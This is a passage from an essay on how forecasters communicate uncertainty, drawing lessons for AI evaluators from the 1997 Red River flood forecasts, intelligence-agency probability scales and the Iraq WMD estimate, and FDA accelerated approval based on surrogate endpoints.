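On 28 February, after a winter of heavy snow, the Service issued an outlook for the Red River with two possible crests, 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49 feet with average precipitation. It repeated the 49-foot figure in March. A blizzard struck on 5 and 6 April, and the Service kept citing 49 feet for the next eight days while forecasters worked out what the new snow would add. The operational forecasts then rose quickly, to 50 feet on 14 April, 52 on 17 April and 54 on 18 April. The National Academies later noted that none of them came with a numerical measure of uncertainty.

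The river crested on 21 April at 54.11 feet, according to Prairie Public's *1997 Red River Flood Part 7* (2007). Three-quarters of Grand Forks residents and everyone in East Grand Forks had to leave. The flood caused about $2 billion in damage, though nobody died. Ten years later, forecasters still remembered the graffiti on the ruined houses, some of it mocking the figure of 49 feet. MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007) quotes one example.

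The National Weather Service's survey of the disaster, *Service Delivery*, reports that many people took 47.5 and 49 feet as the minimum and maximum. The higher figure was roughly a median, with about an even chance that the river would reach or pass it. The Service already had evidence of this, because it had issued 12 such outlooks for East Grand Forks since 1980 and the river had equalled or exceeded the higher figure in six of them. With only 12 cases, the Wilson interval for that proportion is wide, from about 25% to 75%. But even if the towns had been given only the 25% figure, they would have known that 49 feet was not a maximum.

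The outlooks did contain words of caution, and in March the Service's director had publicly predicted the highest floods in 150 years, but neither had as much effect as the figure. It seemed more certain each time it was repeated, though no new evidence supported it. Residents also found it reassuring because it was only 0.2 feet above the 1979 record, and Grand Forks had survived that flood. When the forecasts began to rise in steps of a foot or less, crews kept adding "just one more foot" to the levees until it was too late to switch to places they could have saved.

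Pielke (1999), in *Who decides?*, examined how officials used the flood forecast and who was responsible for allowing for its uncertainty. Those questions matter more than the size of the forecast's error. Officials who hear that the river has an even chance of passing 49 feet can weigh the cost of higher levees against the loss of the town. Forecasters who tell them only "49 feet" have in effect made part of that decision for them, without knowing what another few feet of levee would cost. The officials bore some of the blame, since some of those interviewed knew that forecasts could be off by 2% to 10%. But the river rose above 53.9 feet, so even allowing for a 10% error would not have been enough.

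Past errors alone would not have revealed the full danger either. To predict a river's height, forecasters estimate its flow and convert that to a height using a rating curve based on earlier measurements. The Service raised its April forecasts after realising that this curve was wrong near and above the previous record height, where it had little or no data. METR had the same problem when estimating time horizons longer than its longest tasks. An error record from ordinary floods tends to understate the error in an extraordinary one, so a forecaster who publishes the record should also warn when the current case lies outside it.

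The survey recommended that the Service use its past outlooks to calculate explicit chances of exceeding its outlook figures. It found that users disagreed about what they wanted instead of a single number. Some asked for a range, some for a best estimate, and some for a range only if it was narrow. Others said they would use only the top of the range.

### A percentage of what?

People can misunderstand a probability even if it is well calibrated. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in public places in five cities what that forecast meant. The choices were that it will rain in 30% of the region tomorrow, that it will rain for 30% of the time tomorrow, or that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the last answer, which is correct, but only between a fifth and a third of people in Amsterdam,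 Berlin, Milan and Athens did. In all four European cities, the most common answer was 30% of the time. Several people in New York and Berlin thought the forecast meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

Familiarity with these forecasts did not consistently improve understanding. New Yorkers had seen them since 1965, but people in Amsterdam, who had seen them since 1975, did no better than people in cities with far less exposure. The wording of the answers may also have exaggerated the confusion. In a 1980 study with longer, more careful options, only 3% of respondents in Oregon chose the "time" answer and 3% the "area" answer, although most still misunderstood the forecast in another way. The misreadings made little difference to when people said they would take an umbrella. Those who understood the forecast said they would take one at a 56% chance of rain on average, compared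 with 54% for those who thought it referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to area.

Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the confusion to forecasts that omit the reference class, which is the set of cases that the percentage counts. They recommend adding a sentence to explain that a 30% chance of rain means it rains on three out of ten occasions when forecasters make this prediction. AI evaluators need such a sentence more than weather services do, because the possible readings of their percentages imply very different risks. If AISI says that a model succeeds 30% of the time, an official could take this to mean 30% of attempts on one simulated network, 30% of company networks or 30% of attackers.

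### Better decisions from a stated chance

Whether people make better decisions when given a probability is a separate question. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports that they do. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes experiments on this question in detail.

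In the main experiment, 304 students each played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 winter days. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a day. Not salting cost nothing unless the temperature fell to freezing, and then the company paid $6,000. To minimize long-run losses, a manager should salt whenever the chance of freezing exceeds 1,000 / 6,000, or about 17%. Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. One group saw only that, a second also got a recommendation on whether to salt, a third also got the percentage chance of freezing, and a fourth also got that chance as a number of days in 100. LeClerc also varied the accuracy of the temperature forecasts. Students played for small amounts of real money.

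The table shows results for those who saw the more accurate forecasts first. The losses measure how far their decisions fell short of the best possible policy, on average per day. They are calculated from the true probabilities, so luck does not affect them.

| Shown with the temperature | Loss, accurate forecasts | Loss, inaccurate forecasts | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
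| Recommendation | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Percentage chance | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Days in 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Students who saw a chance of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than those who saw only a temperature. They also lost less when the forecasts became inaccurate. The recommendation was always right given the costs, but it barely helped because most students soon stopped following it. Students were advised to salt on many nights when no frost came, and they stopped because they could see only these false alarms.

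However, when the inaccurate forecasts came first, all four groups made decisions of about the same quality, and trust stayed low even after the forecasts improved. Students given a percentage also chose not to salt too often when the chance of freezing was just above 17%, apparently because that sounded too small to spend money on. In a later experiment, LeClerc gave students both the probability and the recommendation. They made fewer mistakes overall than students given neither, but were about as likely to gamble when they should have salted. This favours giving officials both a probability and advice on what to do about it.

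Ministers' decisions differ from the students' decisions about salting imaginary roads, most importantly in the feedback that follows. The students learned every "morning" whether they had been right, but an official who acts on an evaluation of an AI model may wait years to find out, or never do so.

### When the event almost never happens

That delay undermines calibration as a check on forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose an evaluator gives each of ten AI models a 2% chance of enabling a catastrophic attack within a year, and no attack occurs. The chance of seeing no attacks was about 82% if the 2% estimate was right, and still about 35% if the true figure was 10%. The record is therefore little evidence of whether the evaluator was right or understated the danger fivefold. The Brier score is even less helpful, because until the first disaster the forecaster who gives the lowest probabilities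 scores best, and one who always says zero scores perfectly. Weather services can calibrate rain forecasts because it rains often, but even they had almost no data on the Red River above its record level.

Publishing past errors doesn't depend on disasters in this way. The Weather Service needed only 12 outlooks to show that its higher figure was not a maximum, and an evaluator makes many smaller claims that later tests can contradict. AISI revised its doubling time for cyber abilities from 8 months to 4.7, and someone could score these estimates by comparing what each implied for later models with what AISI later measured. The comparison would be rougher than the Hurricane Center's, because aircraft and satellites can fix a storm's position, whereas AISI would be checking one estimate against another from the same family of tests. If those tests share a flaw, the errors would look too small.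 Officials would still learn how far AISI's figures usually move within a year, which they can't learn from a confidence interval around the latest one.

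## Intelligence agencies and the separation of likelihood from confidence

Unlike a weather service, an intelligence agency may never find out whether it was right, for example about whether a foreign government was planning an attack. Most agencies therefore have no error record like the Hurricane Center's, and they try to convey doubt through the wording of each judgement. American and British agencies now use two scales, one for likelihood (how probable a claim is) and one for analytic confidence (how good the evidence and reasoning behind it are).

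### What "serious possibility" meant

Sherman Kent, a former chairman of the board that oversaw America's National Intelligence Estimates, made the best-known case for fixing the meaning of probability words. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalled that a March 1951 estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

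Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant by the phrase when they approved it. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, though they had gone over the text together. This was the board's 29th estimate, so Kent wondered whether they had spent five months agreeing on wording that they understood differently.

With a colleague, Max Foster, he drew up a table of odds. They first chose 11 phrases and attached a number to each, but the evidence in intelligence work could not support such fine distinctions. The second attempt started from the numbers and had five steps:

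| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent reserved "possible" for important things whose odds nobody could estimate, and he banned modifiers in front of it. He also noticed that, at the lower end of the table, an official who reads that something dangerous is "improbable" may stop worrying about it, even though a 30% chance of it is highly significant. He advised using a few more words to describe such cases.

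Officials sometimes demanded figures that the evidence could not support. Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. It printed a warning in red across the tables in case somebody separated them from the cautions in the text.

Kent's opponents, whom he called the "poets", thought he was giving language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss his intended meaning however carefully he wrote. He gave up on printing the chart in every estimate, and the CIA's introduction to his essay acknowledges that his efforts to put numbers on judgements "did not prevail". A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about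 other terms. Even "probable" may be understood less consistently than the survey suggests, since The Independent reported that people took it and similar phrases to mean anything from about 20% to 90%.

The newspaper also described a case from Britain's old Central Electricity Generating Board, where generators often came back from summer repairs later than planned. Investigators found that the repair crews had expressed doubt about the dates (one repairman had said "probably" and meant 30%), but that the doubt faded as each manager passed the message upwards.

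### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

In September 2002, with Congress about to debate a war with Iraq, senators asked US intelligence agencies for an estimate on the country's weapons of mass destruction. The agencies produced it in under three weeks, though such estimates usually take months. It included a box of confidence levels, which the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. They had moderate confidence that it had no nuclear weapon yet but was "likely" to have one by 2007 to 2009. They had low confidence in their ability to tell when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons, or whether he would attack the United States covertly or share weapons with al-Qaeda.

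The box did not define "high", "moderate" or "low". Its moderate entry put two claims and a probability word under one rating, so readers could not tell whether the doubt was about the present or the future. The worst problem was that the agencies had given their highest rating to a false claim. After the March 2003 invasion, searchers found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

The CIA published an unclassified version of the estimate in October 2002, a week before the vote on the use of force. Two years later the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compared the two texts line by line, as did the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004). These are some of the differences they found:

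| Subject | Secret estimate | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | "We assess" that Iraq has resumed production | Iraq has resumed production |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 tons and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred" tons |
| Small drones | Probably meant to deliver biological agents, though the Air Force disagrees | "Most analysts" believe they are probably meant to deliver biological agents |
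| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies link them to a nuclear programme, but the Energy Department does not | "Most" specialists link them to a nuclear programme, but "some" do not |
| Confidence levels | Listed in a box | Omitted |

The changes had fairly ordinary explanations. The officer responsible for the public paper told the committee that he had cut "we" for reasons of style, because nobody had decided which body would publish it. He thought the heading "key judgments" made it obvious that everything under it was a judgement. Officials did not name the dissenting agencies because Iraq might have learned which cover stories sounded believable. They left out the low-confidence judgements partly to avoid showing Saddam what they thought he was thinking. But the committee noted that a 1998 paper on the same subject had hardly used "we" and had still conveyed uncertainty, with the words "probably"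 and "apparently".

The word "most" also obscured how the agencies were divided and who dissented. On the tubes, the four agencies that analysed evidence of every kind split two against two, and the majority came from adding two agencies that collect intelligence but do not do that kind of analysis. The dissenters included the government's leading experts on each question, the Energy Department on centrifuges and the Air Force on drones.

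The Carnegie Endowment asked why the director of central intelligence had released a paper that distorted the agencies' views so badly. It acknowledged that some omissions had made the public version less alarming. For example, the public version left out a claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered agents. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggeration, but concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

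The committee was just as critical of the secret version. It found that most of the major judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it, and that analysts had presented what they thought as what they knew. Some CIA analysts said afterwards that they would have preferred "we judge" before the flat statement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Restoring every caveat missing from the public version would therefore have given the public a much better picture of the nuclear dispute, but not of the chemical and biological weapons, because the analysts themselves were too sure about those.

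Even the doubts that the agencies did express mostly implied that Iraq was doing more than they had detected. They warned that they were seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because Iraq was hiding the rest. They did not explain that they could not tell a hidden programme from a dormant one. An AI evaluator that lists only the reasons why a model may be more capable than its score indicates would give officials a similarly one-sided account of the uncertainty.

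Printing a caveat doesn't ensure that anyone takes it into account. The White House released the confidence levels and much of the State Department's dissent in July 2003, four months after the invasion. Congressman Peter King promptly put the text into the Congressional Record to defend President Bush. In his introduction to *Key Judgments* (2003), King wrote that it "clearly states the consensus view" that Saddam was trying to rebuild his nuclear capacity, even though the second half of the same text contained the dissent, in which the State Department's intelligence bureau found the evidence inadequate.

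Britain had published its own dossier in September 2002, in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers. Lord Butler, who led the official review, found no deliberate distortion, according to his statement reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004). But he found that the dossier left out the committee's warnings about its limited evidence, and that publication in the committee's name led people to put "more weight" on the intelligence than it could bear. He also found that a group of experts had been right to object to the dossier. Their seniors had overruled them because of a report that the experts were not allowed to see.

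The later Iraq Inquiry agreed with Butler that it was a mistake to combine an assessment of evidence with a case for action, because the two require different language. Sir John Scarlett, who had chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee in 2002, described one practical reform in evidence quoted in the inquiry's chapter *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*. He said that since Butler's report, the front page of every assessment had carried a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. An official who reads only the first page now sees both the judgement and the quality of its evidence.

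### The American and British scales

In 2004 Congress required American agencies to check whether their reports expressed uncertainty properly. The resulting rules are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that analysts know as Directive 203. British analysts use a probability yardstick from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a post in the Cabinet Office. The British ranges are approximate:

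| Directive 203 | Range | British yardstick | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
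| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

The American bands touch, while the British ones have gaps between them, which discourages arguments about whether a judgement is at 79% or 81%. Kent would have disliked the term "realistic possibility", but the British scale gives it a numerical range. The scales also make some AI reports easier to interpret. The NCSC's view that AI is "highly likely" to help hostile hackers means roughly 80 to 90% on the British yardstick, and CAISI's undefined "probably" would mean 55 to 80% if it followed the standard that already binds the American intelligence agencies.

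Directive 203 treats confidence separately from likelihood. Analysts may describe confidence in levels such as "high confidence", but they must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. They must also give the causes of their uncertainty, such as old or missing information, and explain how far the judgement depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should name developments that would change the judgement. The directive also tells them not to avoid difficult judgements "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". This rules out the kind of answer AISI gave when it could not "say for sure" whether Mythos Preview would defeat a defended network.

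Two coins show why confidence needs its own scale. A gambler has tossed one of them 10,000 times and got heads half the time, and has never seen the other. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. Now suppose each coin comes up heads three times in a row. The estimate for the familiar coin hardly moves. For the new coin, if every possible bias seemed equally plausible at the start, the chance of another head becomes

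(3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 80%

Low confidence in this sense means that a little new evidence could change the estimate a lot. If the gambler has to bet before seeing any more tosses, he should make the same bet on either coin, but if he can wait, it is worth paying to see more tosses of the new coin. An official deciding whether to delay an AI model's release for further testing faces a similar choice, and so needs to know both the likelihood and the confidence.

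In practice the two scales overlap. A paper from the National Intelligence University, completed in 2019 and released in 2024, gives an invented example in which analysts write that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but that they have low confidence in this judgment. The paper calls the combination nonsensical, because weak evidence about an invasion can't justify near-certainty. Directive 203 doesn't define the confidence levels. The National Intelligence University found that all the agencies based their confidence levels mainly on the quality of their sources, but that only some also considered the assumptions made, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

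The British scale also rates confidence as high, moderate or low. A British or American confidence rating is of little use unless the analysts give their reasons for it.

### COVID-19's origin on both scales

In January 2025 the CIA said it judged with low confidence that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one. It added that both remained plausible. The CIA's sentence combined confidence with likelihood, which Directive 203 forbids in analytic products, although a statement to the press may not count as one.

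If those are the only two possible origins, "more likely" means any probability above 50%. On the American scale, 52% would be a "roughly even chance", 60% would be "likely" and 96% would be "almost certain". On the British yardstick, 52% falls in a gap between two terms. The low confidence makes a probability near 100% implausible, for the same reason that nobody should be nearly certain about Freedonia on weak evidence. But readers still can't tell whether the CIA's analysts meant 52% or 70%.

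Suppose the CIA's analysts put the probability of a research-related origin at 60%. Under the American rules, they could have written, "COVID-19 likely (55–80%) had a research-related origin. We have low confidence in this judgement." British analysts could have written that such an origin was likely, at about 55 to 75%, and separately rated their analytical confidence as low. Either version would also need a sentence on what evidence was missing, such as early patient records or laboratory records from Wuhan, and which way it would move the judgement. The announcement contained none of this. The CIA had previously declined to choose between the two origins, so readers also needed to know whether new evidence or a new reading of old evidence had changed its position.

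Readers of the original wording may take "low confidence" to mean "low probability" and think the CIA considers a laboratory origin improbable, or they may skip those words and think the CIA has settled the matter. In June 2023 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had reported that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin and the Energy Department favoured a laboratory-related one, all with low confidence. Those positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because when the evidence is poor, a small difference in assumptions can move an analyst from 45% to 55%.

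### Accuracy, rounding and misreading

Researchers can score some intelligence judgements against what happened, as they would score rain forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, each of which analysts had given a numerical probability. The forecasts were well calibrated and distinguished very well between events that happened and events that didn't. The main error was underconfidence. Events the analysts called likely happened even more often than they said. They hedged most on harder questions and on those that mattered most for policy.

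This is encouraging, but the analysts worked for one government, and some of the questions were easy. The forecasts also concerned events whose outcomes later became known. The Iraq estimate was mostly about hidden facts, where analysts got no such feedback and were badly overconfident. An AI evaluator's judgement that a model will pass a harder test next year is like the Canadian forecasts, whereas a judgement that no attacker could get more out of a model is closer to the Iraq estimate.

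Researchers have also measured the accuracy agencies lose by replacing numerical probabilities with words. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to the broad categories that probability words express, including the seven in Directive 203, and scored them again. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

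Suppose the true chance of a coup is 22%. A forecaster who says 22% has an expected Brier score of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.172. If the forecaster instead says "unlikely", which covers 20 to 45%, a reader who takes the midpoint of 32.5% has an expected score that is higher by (0.325 − 0.22)², or about 0.011, which is about 6% worse.

For rare disasters, replacing a numerical probability with a verbal term barely affects the Brier score, but it can make a large difference to a budget. "Almost no chance" covers 1% to 5%. Against a potential loss of £1 billion, a 1% chance would justify spending up to £10 million on perfect protection, and a 5% chance up to £50 million. Directive 203 has no term for chances below 1%, where some of the gravest AI risks may lie.

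Readers can still confuse confidence with likelihood when a report states them separately. Irwin and Mandel (2023), in *Communicating Uncertainty in National Security Intelligence*, asked laypeople and 41 intelligence analysts to translate terms for confidence and likelihood into numbers. Lower confidence shifted the centre of their estimates more than it changed the width of the range, when it should have widened the range and left the centre roughly where it was. Analysts made this mistake too, so experience in the job is not enough to prevent it. The National Intelligence University likewise reported that the 2015 rule on separate sentences had not ended the confusion. Wheaton, in *Looking at the Fine Print*, found a related fault in an estimate on Iran, which gave "high confidence" without a likelihood.

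Statements of confidence may be more useful to readers if analysts say what kind of confidence they mean. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) proposed reporting how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. In their experiment, each of these affected national security professionals' views of a decision differently. An AI evaluator who reported all three would give readers more information than one who reported only "moderate confidence", because that label could describe both a result from a sound but narrow test and a result that experts dispute, and the two call for different follow-up work.

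### Why agencies keep the words

In 1976 America's Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving percentages for the probability of its judgements and letters for its confidence in the sources, but it dropped the experiment. According to the National Intelligence University, critics still object that even confidence levels imply a precision that intelligence work can't support. Kent found this concern persuasive when he abandoned his table of 11 phrases. The tournament results weaken the objection, because forecasters' finer distinctions did carry information. However, tournament questions had clear answers and deadlines, which many intelligence questions lack.

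In experiments with national security professionals, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, found that those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. This is the opposite of the worry that a number will make officials reckless. But people who had to produce the numbers themselves became more overconfident, especially those who were less accurate. This is a good reason to train analysts and score their forecasts before publishing their figures.

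Much intelligence also reaches officials in a hurry. An analyst writing in The Cipher Brief calls the Directive 203 scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and says that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used it. The analyst argues that the best work often happens in emails or phone calls, where nobody consults a seven-point scale. That is a fair objection for phone calls, but government evaluators take weeks to prepare a report on an AI model. The analyst also used a number to clarify a verbal estimate, writing that colleagues were "quite unlikely" to use the scale and adding in brackets that this meant less than 30% of the time.

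Putting the numerical range in brackets after a probability term helps readers interpret it as intended. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, tested ways of showing 924 people what the terms in Directive 203 mean. When the text gave no ranges, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time on average. Adding the ranges in brackets raised this to 66%. Linking to the full table, or showing the range in a box that appeared when readers hovered over the term, made little difference.

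## Drug regulators and approval based on substitute measurements

Intelligence analysts can attach a range of percentages to the word "likely", but American drug law gives no percentage for its similar phrase, "reasonably likely". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to apply that phrase when it approves a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that stands in for how patients feel, how well they function or how long they live. AI evaluators make a similar substitution when they test a model on a simulated network instead of a real target. Drug regulators have dealt with the resulting uncertainty for decades, and some of their rules about disclosing it have legal force.

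### Fewer extra heartbeats and more deaths

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and leave the survivor with extra beats, in which a lower chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. Doctors therefore had good reason to think that drugs suppressing the extra beats would prevent sudden deaths.

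The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea. Its researchers enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and whose extra beats a drug could suppress, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone who took part. They then assigned 1,498 patients at random to a placebo or to one of two drugs, encainide and flecainide. The final report on the two drugs, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), gives these deaths after an average of ten months:

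| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers stopped both drugs early.

Drug company records already covered more than 3,000 patients on these two drugs and had shown no sign of the danger, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1990). This was probably because some people with damaged hearts die whatever they take, and without a placebo group nobody could see that too many were dying. More records of the same kind would have reduced the sampling error without revealing the harm.

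A surrogate can mislead even if the theory behind it is right, because a drug may affect patients in more than one way:

effect on deaths = effect through the surrogate + effect through every other route

If a drug prevents one death per 100 patients by suppressing extra beats but causes six in other ways, the net result is five more deaths per 100. The surrogate would still have correctly predicted the benefit of suppressing extra beats. These figures are only an illustration, because the CAST researchers could not identify the mechanism behind the extra deaths.

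A surrogate can also be a symptom of the disease rather than a cause of the harm. The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance document, gives the example of fever, which a drug may lower without affecting the underlying infection. Blood pressure is a much better surrogate, because many different drugs that lower it have also reduced strokes and heart disease. The FDA considers this kind of evidence the strongest support for a surrogate. It wants to see that treatments that change the measurement more also help patients more. A correlation among patients is weaker evidence, since extra heartbeats were also correlated with death.

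### What "reasonably likely" requires

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the AIDS crisis, when people were dying while drugs went through long trials. Congress wrote it into law in 1997. It covers drugs for serious conditions that lack good treatments. The FDA sorts surrogate measurements by the strength of the evidence for them. A validated surrogate, such as blood pressure, can support ordinary approval, while one that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" can support accelerated approval. Many familiar disease markers have too little evidence to support either.

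A company must provide substantial evidence from controlled trials that its drug changes the surrogate, and the change must be reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Statistics can largely establish whether the drug changes the surrogate, but whether that change predicts a benefit is a question of validity, which the FDA calls "a matter of judgment". Its reviewers consider how well scientists understand the disease, whether patients with better surrogate measurements do better, whether other drugs that changed the surrogate helped patients, and how large and lasting the effect is.

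Neither the law nor the FDA defines how likely "reasonably likely" is, according to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a review by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Two reviewers can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about approval. Readers of the decision can't tell whether the FDA thinks the drug has a 55% or a 90% chance of helping. The FDA replies that the evidence needed differs too much from case to case for a general rule, and that for a rare disease there may never be several trials to compare. This is a good argument against a single threshold, but the FDA could still publish its estimate for each drug.

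In return for early approval, the company must run a confirmatory trial, which normally measures the benefit to patients directly. The FDA says it should not consider accelerated approval if such a trial would be infeasible. The pathway is therefore meant only for uncertainty that a later trial can resolve.

In 2022 the inspector general found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had trials past their original completion dates (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*). Congress responded that December by allowing the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before approval, telling it to set conditions for the trial's progress, and making companies report on that progress about every 180 days instead of once a year.

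The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) explains how the agency intends to use the first power. To count as underway, a trial must have a realistic completion date, the company's progress must make that date credible, and the first patients must have enrolled. Recruiting is harder after approval because patients are less willing to risk getting a placebo once they can get the drug from a doctor. This document and the 2024 guidance are both drafts, but the powers in the 2022 law apply regardless. By May 2026 the FDA had not published a final version of its overall framework, according to *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* (Anbil, 2026).

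### The sentence on the label

Doctors look up what a drug is for in the "Indications and Usage" section of its label. For a drug with accelerated approval, federal rules require this section to include a short description of the drug's limitations and any uncertainty about its benefits. The FDA's *Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2019) offers model sentences and recommends that the company name the surrogate that supported the approval and state that continued approval may depend on a confirmatory trial. Where readers need more context, the company can add a sentence such as "An improvement in survival or disease-related symptoms have not been established."

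The FDA wants a drug's label to state the basis for approval immediately after the approved use, with no separate heading or paragraph. A doctor who looks up the use then also sees the uncertainty. When a confirmatory trial succeeds, the company revises the label and removes the warnings that no longer apply.

The weak point in the guidance is its view that naming the surrogate may be enough to inform readers. An oncologist knows that "tumor response rate" does not measure survival, but a patient may assume that a shrinking tumor means a longer life.

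*Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (2011), a randomised trial by Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin with nearly 3,000 American adults, tested whether an explanation helps people choose between drugs. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown only to lower cholesterol and the other shown to reduce heart attacks. Without any explanation, 59% chose the drug that reduced heart attacks, compared with 71% of those who also read that improving a surrogate such as cholesterol does not always help patients. In a third group, which was directly advised to ask for a drug shown to reduce heart attacks, 71% also chose it.

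A brief explanation changed about one choice in eight, and explicit advice worked no better. This fits LeClerc's experiments with winter roads, in which a recommendation alone barely improved decisions. But even with an explanation, 29% of participants chose the drug with the weaker evidence, and 39% wrongly believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs. A reader with that belief could easily mistake an honest sentence about uncertainty for a legal formality.

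### Aducanumab and the question nobody put to the advisers

Biogen developed aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, to clear amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The company ran two trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. When the remaining data came in, patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined about 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose had declined about 2% more than those on placebo.

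The EMERGE result had a p-value of 0.012, meaning that a useless drug would produce a difference at least that large about 1.2% of the time. But Biogen had two chances to get such a result. The probability that at least one of two trials of a useless drug would do so is

1 − (1 − 0.012)² ≈ 0.024

or about twice as high. Critics made the same correction, according to Alzforum's *Advisory Committee Again Urges FDA to Vote No on Aducanumab*, and pointed out that when the FDA had relied on a single main trial in the past, the p-value was typically below 0.01.

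Biogen argued that ENGAGE failed because its patients received less of the effective dose, and that those who received the most responded much like patients in EMERGE. The FDA's statistician, Tristan Massie, distrusted EMERGE instead. The placebo group had declined unusually fast, and side effects may have revealed who was taking the drug (Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* describes both objections). He found "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing", as quoted in RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*.

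In November 2020, the FDA took the matter to its outside advisers with a briefing document it had written jointly with Biogen. At one point, FDA staff had asked Biogen to move an FDA-drafted paragraph into the company's own section. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) concludes that the document did not adequately represent the disagreement within the FDA. The FDA's internal review found that a joint document was the wrong choice when the agency's offices disagreed so much. However, Massie presented his objections to the advisers separately, and they referred to his review repeatedly.

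Ten of the 11 advisers voted that EMERGE could not serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain. Five agreed that Biogen had strong evidence of an effect on amyloid, the surrogate, and six were uncertain. The FDA never asked them whether less amyloid was likely to mean slower decline, although its eventual decision depended on that.

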